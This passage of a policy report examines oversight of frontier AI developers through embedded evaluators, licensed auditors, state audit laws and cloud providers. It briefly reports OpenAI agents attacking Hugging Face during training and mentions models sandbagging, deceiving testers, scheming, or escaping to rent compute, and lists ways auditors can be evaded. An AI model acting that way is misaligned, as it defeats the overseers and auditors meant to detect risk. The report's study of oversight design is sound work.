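These conditions would correct several weaknesses in METR's work so far, such as the silent exit and the narrow scope of the Hugging Face investigation, but they would not give an evaluator any power over the developer's decisions. The signatories describe embedding as a complement to wider outside oversight. They also want someone to codify and enforce conditions like these, which a developer can ignore for now.

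The Forum already had a general standard for evaluations, AEF-1, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. In each evaluation, it must also disclose potential conflicts, including ownership stakes and whether any staff involved currently work for the developer or a direct competitor.

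*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the AEF-1 standard has large gaps. Its employment question covers only current jobs, so someone who has just left the developer, or is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models and now assesses OpenAI's. Public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

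The Forum could fix these gaps with a few more questions. The evaluator's hope of being invited back is a harder problem, because disclosing the pressure it creates does not remove that pressure. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this problem, and METR's account of its own compromises suggests that this is right.

### The first embedded teams and their capacity

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

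OpenAI followed on November 16 with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a test of how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

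Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI offers the partners "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. That is much more access than testers would have with only a finished model, but OpenAI still chooses which parts of its work they can access.

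The number of qualified people is a more basic limit. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. That is two person-years on one type of risk, scheming, at one developer. Placing a team of that size at each of the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI would take 30 scheming specialists at once, and testing for biology or cyberattack risks would take additional people. The teams would also have to keep up with models that the public never sees, since OpenAI alone was training several in May and June.

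METR is already stretched across Anthropic, OpenAI and its planned second study of the whole industry. In the Hugging Face investigation, three people had 18 person-days on site for about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, or roughly 70 per person-day. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, finds that Apollo, METR and CAISI all lack the time and access they need for rigorous testing. Funding is part of the reason. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that the philanthropy that has supported much of this work is unpredictable and too small.

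In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges considers METR understaffed and too close to Anthropic socially, and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is currently a poor one because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. But Gyges goes too far in suggesting that embedding METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR has publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning at least once, and Anthropic responded by letting it see more.

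Apollo Research argues that the shortage of evaluators can be partly eased because detecting scheming takes different skills from building a product, so one outside group can develop them and serve several developers. It adds that this works only if such assessments become normal practice instead of a favour from one cooperative company. Regular demand would also give evaluators a reason to hire and train more people.

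### Researchers without a contract

Many more people, including university researchers, security specialists and journalists, could test models already on the market. They do not need an invitation to use a public chatbot, but trying to make it misbehave may break its terms of service. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), examined the policies of seven major developers and found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. The leading companies' terms prohibited much safety research, so researchers who jailbroke a model to study a national security threat risked losing their account or facing legal action. Some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws.

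The brief proposes a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to punish testing done in good faith. Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have similar protection. Many software companies promise not to pursue them, the field has established practices for reporting flaws privately, and the US Department of Justice offers legal safeguards. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for comparable protection. AI developers had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but by early 2025 some paid for reports of security flaws while few encouraged research on safety.

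A developer may reasonably worry that criminals would pose as researchers. A safe harbour could limit this risk by protecting only those who report what they find and do no harm with it, as is the practice in software security. It would cost little compared with an embedded team, and it would bring in people who do not depend on any developer for access or income. But they would see only what a paying customer sees, so they could not have found the message board at OpenAI.

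## Licensed auditors and private verification bodies

METR and Apollo Research negotiate the terms of their work with each developer. No authority examines their qualifications beforehand or can bar them from the work if they do it badly. Advocates of a regulated profession want the state to license the people who check frontier developers, much as it licenses the accountants who check company finances. Developers would then have to satisfy auditors who could lose their licenses.

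Most of these proposals concern audits, which are narrower than open-ended evaluations. An evaluator who attacks a filter reports what happened, for example that the filter held for seven hours. An auditor starts from a written standard, such as a rule that the filter must hold for ten hours, and gathers evidence to judge whether the company meets it. Customers, courts and regulators can then use the auditor's verdict.

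An auditor's verdict depends on the quality of the standard. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper that makes the fullest case for the profession, concedes that nobody has yet written generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. Companies can learn to satisfy a checklist without becoming safer, so the paper recommends that auditors also do open-ended red teaming.

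The paper's argument for private auditors is that most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. Private firms would do the audits, while public authorities would set minimum requirements and punish negligence. This division would also avoid giving one institution all the power over AI oversight. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that could gain business from auditing, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the product-testing company UL Solutions.

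### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have "deep, secure access to non-public information".

The audit covers the whole company because a correct finding about one product can mislead. The company may run a more dangerous model internally, loosen a filter after the auditor leaves, or build an unsafe agent from components that were safe separately. A thief who copied the weights from a poorly guarded server could run the model without the product's filters.

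Since audits differ in depth, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on a result.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled prompting; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
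| AAL-2, moderate | Key systems with every safeguard removable; samples of logs and training data; complete safety arguments; decision records; staff from several departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | The internals of all models; training data; detailed computing records; internal messages about safety; any person or process | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware |
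| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records from the hardware; facilities and staff at short notice | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months, and the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. An AAL-2 audit takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly. The auditor checks that the model being examined is the one customers use and looks for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. This should expose negligence and selective reporting, but the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them.

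AAL-3 removes the need for most of that trust. The lead auditor stays for several years and reviews major decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the developer must fund the audit. AAL-4 borrows from arms control verification and could support an agreement between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams would inspect the company, and some would destructively test samples of its hardware for signs of tampering.

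The paper estimates, with high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. It places the best current practice at AAL-1, citing a METR review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first examples. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it projected that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments.

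METR's embedded team at Anthropic can probably see as much about the risks it studies as an AAL-2 auditor could. A full AAL-2 audit would cover more of the company's practices and measure them against a standard.

### Regulatory markets

In 2019 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a "regulatory market" for AI safety. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate for a type of accident, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, while the government concentrated on supervising them.

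California came close to trying this. The bill SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for state-approved private bodies that would certify AI models. Later versions called such bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes summaries of the successive versions. Under the 2025 version, a developer with a new model would have gone through roughly these steps:

1. A private body applies to the state's attorney general with a plan for keeping the risks of the models it certifies acceptable. The plan has to deal with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape. If the plan and the body meet the state's requirements, the attorney general approves the body for three years.
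2. The developer picks one of the approved bodies and pays it to examine the model.
3. The body certifies the model if it meets the body's requirements, and withdraws the certificate if the model later falls short.
4. Each year the body reports to the attorney general and the legislature on whether the available tests and safeguards are adequate.
5. If the model injures someone who then sues, the court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, provided the model had a certificate at the time. The injured person can still try to prove otherwise.

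Giving certified developers legal protection gives them a strong reason to take part, but it also makes lenient verifiers more attractive, because a certificate that is easy to get would bring the same protection as one that is hard to get. The private body, more than the state, would also decide what level of risk is acceptable, whereas Hadfield and Clark's design leaves that decision to the government.

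The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 contains neither the certificates nor the presumption. Legislators had also removed a proposed state commission and a requirement that the state write minimum safety standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed these changes in a letter but still considered any state framework for IVOs premature.

### Illinois, the European Union and California

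Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

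The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. The payment cannot depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but does not need a licence. It can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may require it to read documents on company premises and may restrict note-taking.

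The lead auditor signs a report that covers whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, the strength of the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and material that could harm security or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. State officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version, so they cannot easily tell whether a redaction hides something they should know.

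The larger weakness is that the auditor checks compliance with the act's transparency and risk-management rules, which require each developer to write its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. A company with lax thresholds could pass its audit by following them. The act also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which equal 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

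Still, the audit would catch a company that publishes a strict policy and ignores it. Annual visits also suit the parts of a company that change slowly, such as its chain of responsibility. They are less useful for a model that the company releases and replaces between audits, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends separate reviews after each release or serious incident.

The European Union asks for tests of the model itself. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers that sign the chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models in addition to their own testing. They may skip the independent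 tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early for suitable evaluators and could not appoint any.

Under the Code, the developer again chooses the outside evaluators. Their reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the developer publishes a summary of its own risk report only where this would help others assess or reduce the risk. The exception for developers that search for qualified evaluators and find none is understandable because there are so few, but it means a model can go without outside evaluation because of the shortage.

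California is setting rules for AI auditors but does not require developers to use them. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final law, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how an auditor qualifies as an independent verification organization (IVO) and how it can lose that status. The grounds the agency must consider for removal include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. IVOs must report their methods and any relevant changes in their funding to the agency and the legislature every year, but the law does not require anyone to publish the assessments. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a completed audit counts as evidence but does not settle the case.

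A companion law covers auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), these auditors must join a public registry by January 1, 2029, or stop offering such audits, and the state can remove them for misconduct. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. MLex (2026) expects other states to pass similar laws next year, so weaknesses in California's rules could spread.

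### The argument for accreditation

Avani Desai, chief executive of the auditing firm Schellman, argues that a requirement for independent assessment means little until someone defines who is qualified and what independence involves (Desai 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Her example is the White House accord of September 29, in which large AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord does not define who may do this work or how they should handle conflicts of interest, so a superficial assessment could satisfy it as well as a thorough one.

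In a scenario Desai describes, a developer hires a firm that helped design its safety controls. The two agree on a narrow scope, the firm issues a favourable report, and customers take it as an endorsement of the whole system. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties before the work starts, published methods, and an independent review of each assessor's quality. Accreditation, in which a recognised body examines the assessor, would help confirm competence and impartiality.

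Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so a rule that favoured accredited firms would probably bring it customers. But the gap Desai identifies is real, and the Illinois act shares part of it, because it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which do not yet exist in any detail for frontier AI.

Accreditation could reward the wrong skills. Accounting and cybersecurity firms know how to inspect controls and document evidence, while groups such as METR know how a model might deceive its testers. Desai accepts that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. A scheme she helped to write could still favour firms like hers, which already have their paperwork in order. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests tiered certificates with separate endorsements for specialities, under which a lead auditor could subcontract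 work on biology or scheming to a small specialist group.

### Competition by leniency

Accreditation also does little about the main objection to private verifiers, that a developer who chooses and pays its verifier will tend to choose a lenient one. Major licensed firms audited both Enron and Wirecard before they collapsed in accounting scandals. *Frontier AI Auditing* attributes such failures to auditors' dependence on a few large clients, and says that letting companies pick their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

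Auditors' independence is likely to be at greater risk in the market for frontier audits. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees counts as a threat to its independence. A firm that audited only the five developers with CAISI agreements would get an average of 20% of its fees from each. Large accounting firms could stay below those thresholds because they have many other clients, but they would need the specialists' help.

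The simplest remedy is to revoke a lenient verifier's licence. This would deter blatant misconduct, such as certifying a model without testing it. It works less well against generous judgement calls, because catastrophes are rare and a lenient verifier might operate for years before being exposed. To catch such leniency, the government would have to inspect the audits. The paper proposes a body to do this, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to supervise the auditors of listed companies. Even so, a regulator would hesitate to close down a verifier if only three or four were competent.

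Rotation would make a developer change its verifier every few years. The new verifier would have a reason to look for what the last one missed, and a firm with a fixed term would have less to gain from pleasing the client. Neither SB 315 nor SB 813 requires rotation. It is expensive where the work takes months to learn, and frequent changes would disrupt the multiyear engagements of AAL-3. The developer would still choose the replacement, so firms hoping for the next contract would have reason to seem easy to work with.

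Having the regulator assign verifiers goes further, because a verifier could no longer win customers through a reputation for leniency. The developer could still pay through a fee to the state, and experiments with pollution auditors in India suggest that changing who assigns and pays auditors makes their reports more honest. Mandatory insurance could be an alternative, because an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has its own reason to want a strict verifier.

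Assigning verifiers to developers would weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark's proposal depends on, because developers could no longer reward a verifier for a faster or better method. It would also let politicians send a friendly verifier to a company they favour. Choosing licensed firms at random would reduce that danger, and the regulator could preserve some competition by giving more work to firms whose findings hold up when a second team repeats the audit. This would require more qualified auditors than exist today. Until there are enough, a regulator could at least have the right to veto a developer's choice.

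## Cloud and compute providers

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Because the model runs on the cloud company's machines, the company already holds some of the evidence that an auditor has to request from the developer. It can also switch the machines off.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for giving cloud companies a role in AI regulation. It calls them compute providers ("compute" is the industry's word for computing power) and compares them to banks, which have to identify their clients, keep records and act against illicit payments. Few companies can host frontier training, and each typically serves several AI firms, so a regulator could watch much of the industry through them.

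### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues give the provider four roles. As a securer, it protects the buildings, hardware and network, while the developer protects its own software and manages its staff's access. If both do this well, they can probably keep out opportunistic thieves. Heim and colleagues consider the usual measures almost certainly inadequate against hackers working for a state, and suggest tougher legal standards for providers that host frontier models.

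As a record keeper, the provider stores information about who rented which machines and for how long. It already collects most of this for billing. The records would help a government follow trends in AI development, find the legal entity behind a model and reconstruct events after an accident.

As a verifier, the provider also checks what the developer says. Suppose a developer tells the government that it trained several small models, each below the reporting threshold, rather than one large one. The provider compares this claim with how its machines were actually used and flags any mismatch. It could also withhold the chips for a very large training run until the developer proves it has notified the government.

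A provider acting as an enforcer restricts or cuts off a customer's computing power when the law requires it or the customer has broken the provider's terms. It can also slow a suspicious job while someone investigates. Heim and colleagues want to keep this role distinct from verification because the reason for a cut-off may come from elsewhere, such as the police, and some violations that a provider finds will call for a milder response.

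Providers already suspend accounts, so this part of the scheme needs no new technology. Stopping one dangerous model while the customer's other work continues is harder, and in 2024 a provider could not do it without looking at the customer's code or data.

### What a provider can see without the developer's help

Heim and colleagues reviewed providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers about the data they collect. These data differ in what they reveal and in how easily a customer could falsify them.

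| Record | What it can reveal | How a customer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | By faking much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The largest run the customer could have carried out | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training, and roughly how large it is | By changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
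| Activity of each chip's processor and memory | The same, more precisely | By changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | What the model is learning | No need, since the provider normally cannot look |

The second row is enough for a useful estimate. The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that capacity actually in use, times the length of the run in seconds. Take a customer who rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and average utilisation is 40%:

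20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This customer would pass the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations after about two weeks. It would finish at around 60% of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the Illinois act, and would cross it if it kept the chips for another 55 days. The provider can work this out from its invoices without asking the developer.

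The estimate is weakest on utilisation, which invoices don't record. At full capacity, the same rental would produce almost 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Billing records therefore set an upper limit and show that a run may have come near the threshold, but measurements of the chips are needed to determine whether it crossed it. The assumed speed of the chip also matters. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation, which implies a chip about 40% slower than the one in this example. A reporting rule would have to specify these assumptions, or two honest providers could report different totals for the same job.

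Providers can probably also tell training apart from other work. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little communication with the internet. They cite a classifier that used records of more than 3,000 jobs and told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But in such studies, researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups. A 5% error rate may also be too high if every false alarm goes to a regulator.

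### What the records miss

A provider can count the operations in a training run without knowing what the run is for. It can't tell from the count whether the model is learning from novels or from the genomes of viruses, or which safety tests the developer ran. Providers promise not to read customers' code and data unless the law compels them or they must do so to keep the machines working. Cryptographic checks might eventually let a developer prove facts about its training data and safety tests without revealing anything else.

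Many safety failures also don't change how much computing power a developer uses. A provider that measured only computing power would have had no reason for alarm when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a training run.

A developer who wants to hide a large training run could divide it among several providers or accounts, as money launderers split payments to stay below a bank's reporting limit. To catch this, Heim and colleagues propose that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total, and share information with each other. Methods for classifying workloads would still need regular updates, because new training techniques change what a run looks like from outside.

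Some developers have no outside provider. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Meta also runs its own computers. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal computing, which would at least give a government records to inspect. But Google would then be both developer and provider, so nobody outside the company would own the safeguard.

### Know-your-customer rules

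*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes extending know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banking to cloud companies. At the time, US providers had no duty to check who was renting their most advanced chips. Under the proposal, the government would set a regularly reviewed threshold of computing power, high enough to leave ordinary customers unaffected. For customers above it, providers would verify identity, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile. The government could then order providers to refuse a customer.

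Egan and Heim point out that a government can't recall a chip after its export, whereas a provider can end a rental at any time. They add that an AI model that escaped its developer's control might try to rent computers to copy itself onto, and a provider could stop it by verifying that its customers are real legal entities.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, that would have made American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers would also have had to report any transaction that they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, could help a foreign customer train a large model with potential for malicious hacking.

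This plan was broader than the 2023 proposal in that its identity checks covered foreign customers of every size, but narrower in that it exempted American customers, including most of the leading frontier developers. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objected that the plan would be ineffective, put American cloud companies at a disadvantage and create new privacy risks. These objections carry less weight against a scheme that covers only the few customers able to train a frontier model. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised the department to start with identity checks alone, because it would still have to work out how to tell whether a model had the "potential capabilities" in question. This criticism is stronger, since a provider can't determine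 a model's abilities from billing records.

The rule seems to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind the rule.

The Commerce Department has since pursued part of the same aim through export controls, but these leave a gap for rented computing power. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that since 2009 the department has not treated such rentals as exports, so a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calculates that reported rentals could raise China's supply of AI computing power by at least 60% in 2026. The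 Remote Access Security Act would give the department clear authority over these rentals. It passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January and was in a Senate committee in March.

The department's January 2026 rule requires exporters applying for certain chip licences to show that the buyer will use rigorous KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips (Federal Register, 2026). Applicants must also list remote users with ties to eight countries, including China and Russia.

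A wider rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the receiving data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

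"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The chips in the earlier example would score 16,000 each for 16-bit numbers, so 750 of them would reach the limit. The rule also counts chips in different data centres together if they work as one system, so it is harder to avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

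These rules push providers to learn who their customers are and how much computing power those customers use, which a safety regulator would also need to know. For now, the rules serve to keep American chips from rival countries, so an American developer could train a dangerous model on rented chips without triggering any of them.

### Policing the developer's own customers

Providers' second job is selling access to developers' models. Many businesses use Claude or the models behind ChatGPT through an account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company then deals directly with the person who might misuse the model, and the developer may know little about them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue through cloud companies between January and September 2026, compared with 11%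 in 2023.

A cloud company has a milder conflict of interest in banning a fraudster than in suspending a frontier developer. Banning the fraudster loses it one customer and protects its reputation, while suspending the developer would cost it billions.

Monitoring conflicts with customers' privacy, however. Under Microsoft's 2025 terms for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, an automated system looked for signs of abuse, and Microsoft could keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days so that staff could review suspicious ones. Approved customers could opt out of the storage and the human review. A hospital or law firm has good reasons to opt out, but the provider is then less able to notice when someone inside the organisation, or a thief with its password, misuses the model.

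In February 2025 Microsoft publicly named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as members of a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI services. Microsoft accused the group of bypassing the safeguards and reselling access to people who made harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. It had already filed a lawsuit and seized a website that the group relied on.

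In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings from mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had examined its own business records and had not read the customer's content. This supports the claim by Heim and colleagues that ordinary records can be enough to act on. But Microsoft examined these records only after the Guardian's report, although it already had them.

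Neither case involved a frontier developer, and Microsoft was a victim in the first. The two cases are good evidence that a provider will act against customers who damage or publicly embarrass it, but weak evidence that it would act against a valuable partner.

Governments may also prefer to deal directly with the developer. IAPS reports that the US commerce secretary told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. Anthropic then shut off access itself. IAPS notes that it is unclear whether the commerce department's existing powers cover remote use of a model.

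### Providers that own part of the developer

When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Lichtenberg values these stakes at about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offering price. Amazon also holds notes that could raise its share to 23.6% if it converted them all. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, committed $10 billion to a share placement that Microsoft also joined.

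Anthropic also pays its cloud providers. It has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the machines.

OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI.

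Amazon and Google can't vote their Anthropic shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the non-voting class belongs mainly to strategic business partners. This limits their control over Anthropic but doesn't remove their conflict of interest, which comes from the value of the shares. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about $16 billion on paper. That is more than the roughly $11 billion a year, on average, that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, and Amazon could lose both by suspending a training run.

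There is no well-known case of a cloud company cutting off a frontier developer that it partly owns, though providers may never have had grounds to do so. A provider seems unlikely to be the first to act on its own initiative, because the commercial pressure that tempts a developer to hurry would also tempt its provider to allow it. Outside ownership of a safeguard should remove this kind of shared pressure.

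The conflict could also make a provider too harsh. Google and Amazon sell their own models, Gemini and Nova, to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners may put their own computing needs first and learn things about its operations that help them compete. It describes the resulting conflicts as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". If Google suspended Anthropic's account over a safety concern, Anthropic could plausibly reply that a competitor was using safety as an excuse.

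The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined these partnerships in a January 2025 staff report, which covered Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. It found that the cloud companies had gained equity, rights to a share of revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. FTC staff warned that the deals could make it costly for a developer to switch providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information.

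The report was about competition, but its findings have mixed implications for safety. A provider would be a better verifier if it had inside information and a stronger enforcer if its customer could not easily leave. Both advantages depend on the provider wanting to use them. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the FTC's chair, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

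### Taking the decision away from the provider

Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where a provider and a developer have close ties, and suggest several remedies.

A legal duty is the most direct option. The law could forbid providers to supply computing power above a fixed threshold until the developer showed proof that it had notified the government. Amazon would then not have to decide whether Anthropic deserved trust, and a regulator could check afterwards whether Amazon had asked for the proof. In the United States this would probably require a new statute. Heim and colleagues note that the president's emergency economic powers apply to dealings with foreigners, and that the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from American companies but does not establish continuous oversight.

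Reporting to the government would make it harder for a developer to make false statements about its training runs. The developer would declare the size of its runs and the provider would separately report the chip-hours, so both companies would have to misreport to hide a run. To protect privacy, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That could work for a neutral provider, but a provider that owns shares in the developer would have to judge whether its own investment looks suspicious. In that case, automatic reports would be safer, with random inspections and protection for whistleblowers. A government register of chip sales would provide another check, though Nvidia, the largest seller, is not neutral either because of its investments.

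Providers could also separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who manage the investment and sell the computing power. The enforcement unit would have its own budget, report to the board and receive no bonuses linked to the developer's growth. This would help in routine cases, such as when a salesperson wants to overlook a missing document, but less with a decision that could cost the company billions, because the board responsible for both groups would be involved. Heim and colleagues consider stronger measures, including licensing the providers themselves and using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships.

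The most workable arrangement would leave the provider with the tasks that need its machines: counting operations, checking identities and carrying out suspensions. A public authority would set the thresholds and order the suspensions. The authority would need help from other governments, since strict rules in one country give customers a reason to rent chips in another. It would also need its own inspectors for developers, such as Google, that own their data centres.

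## Insurers

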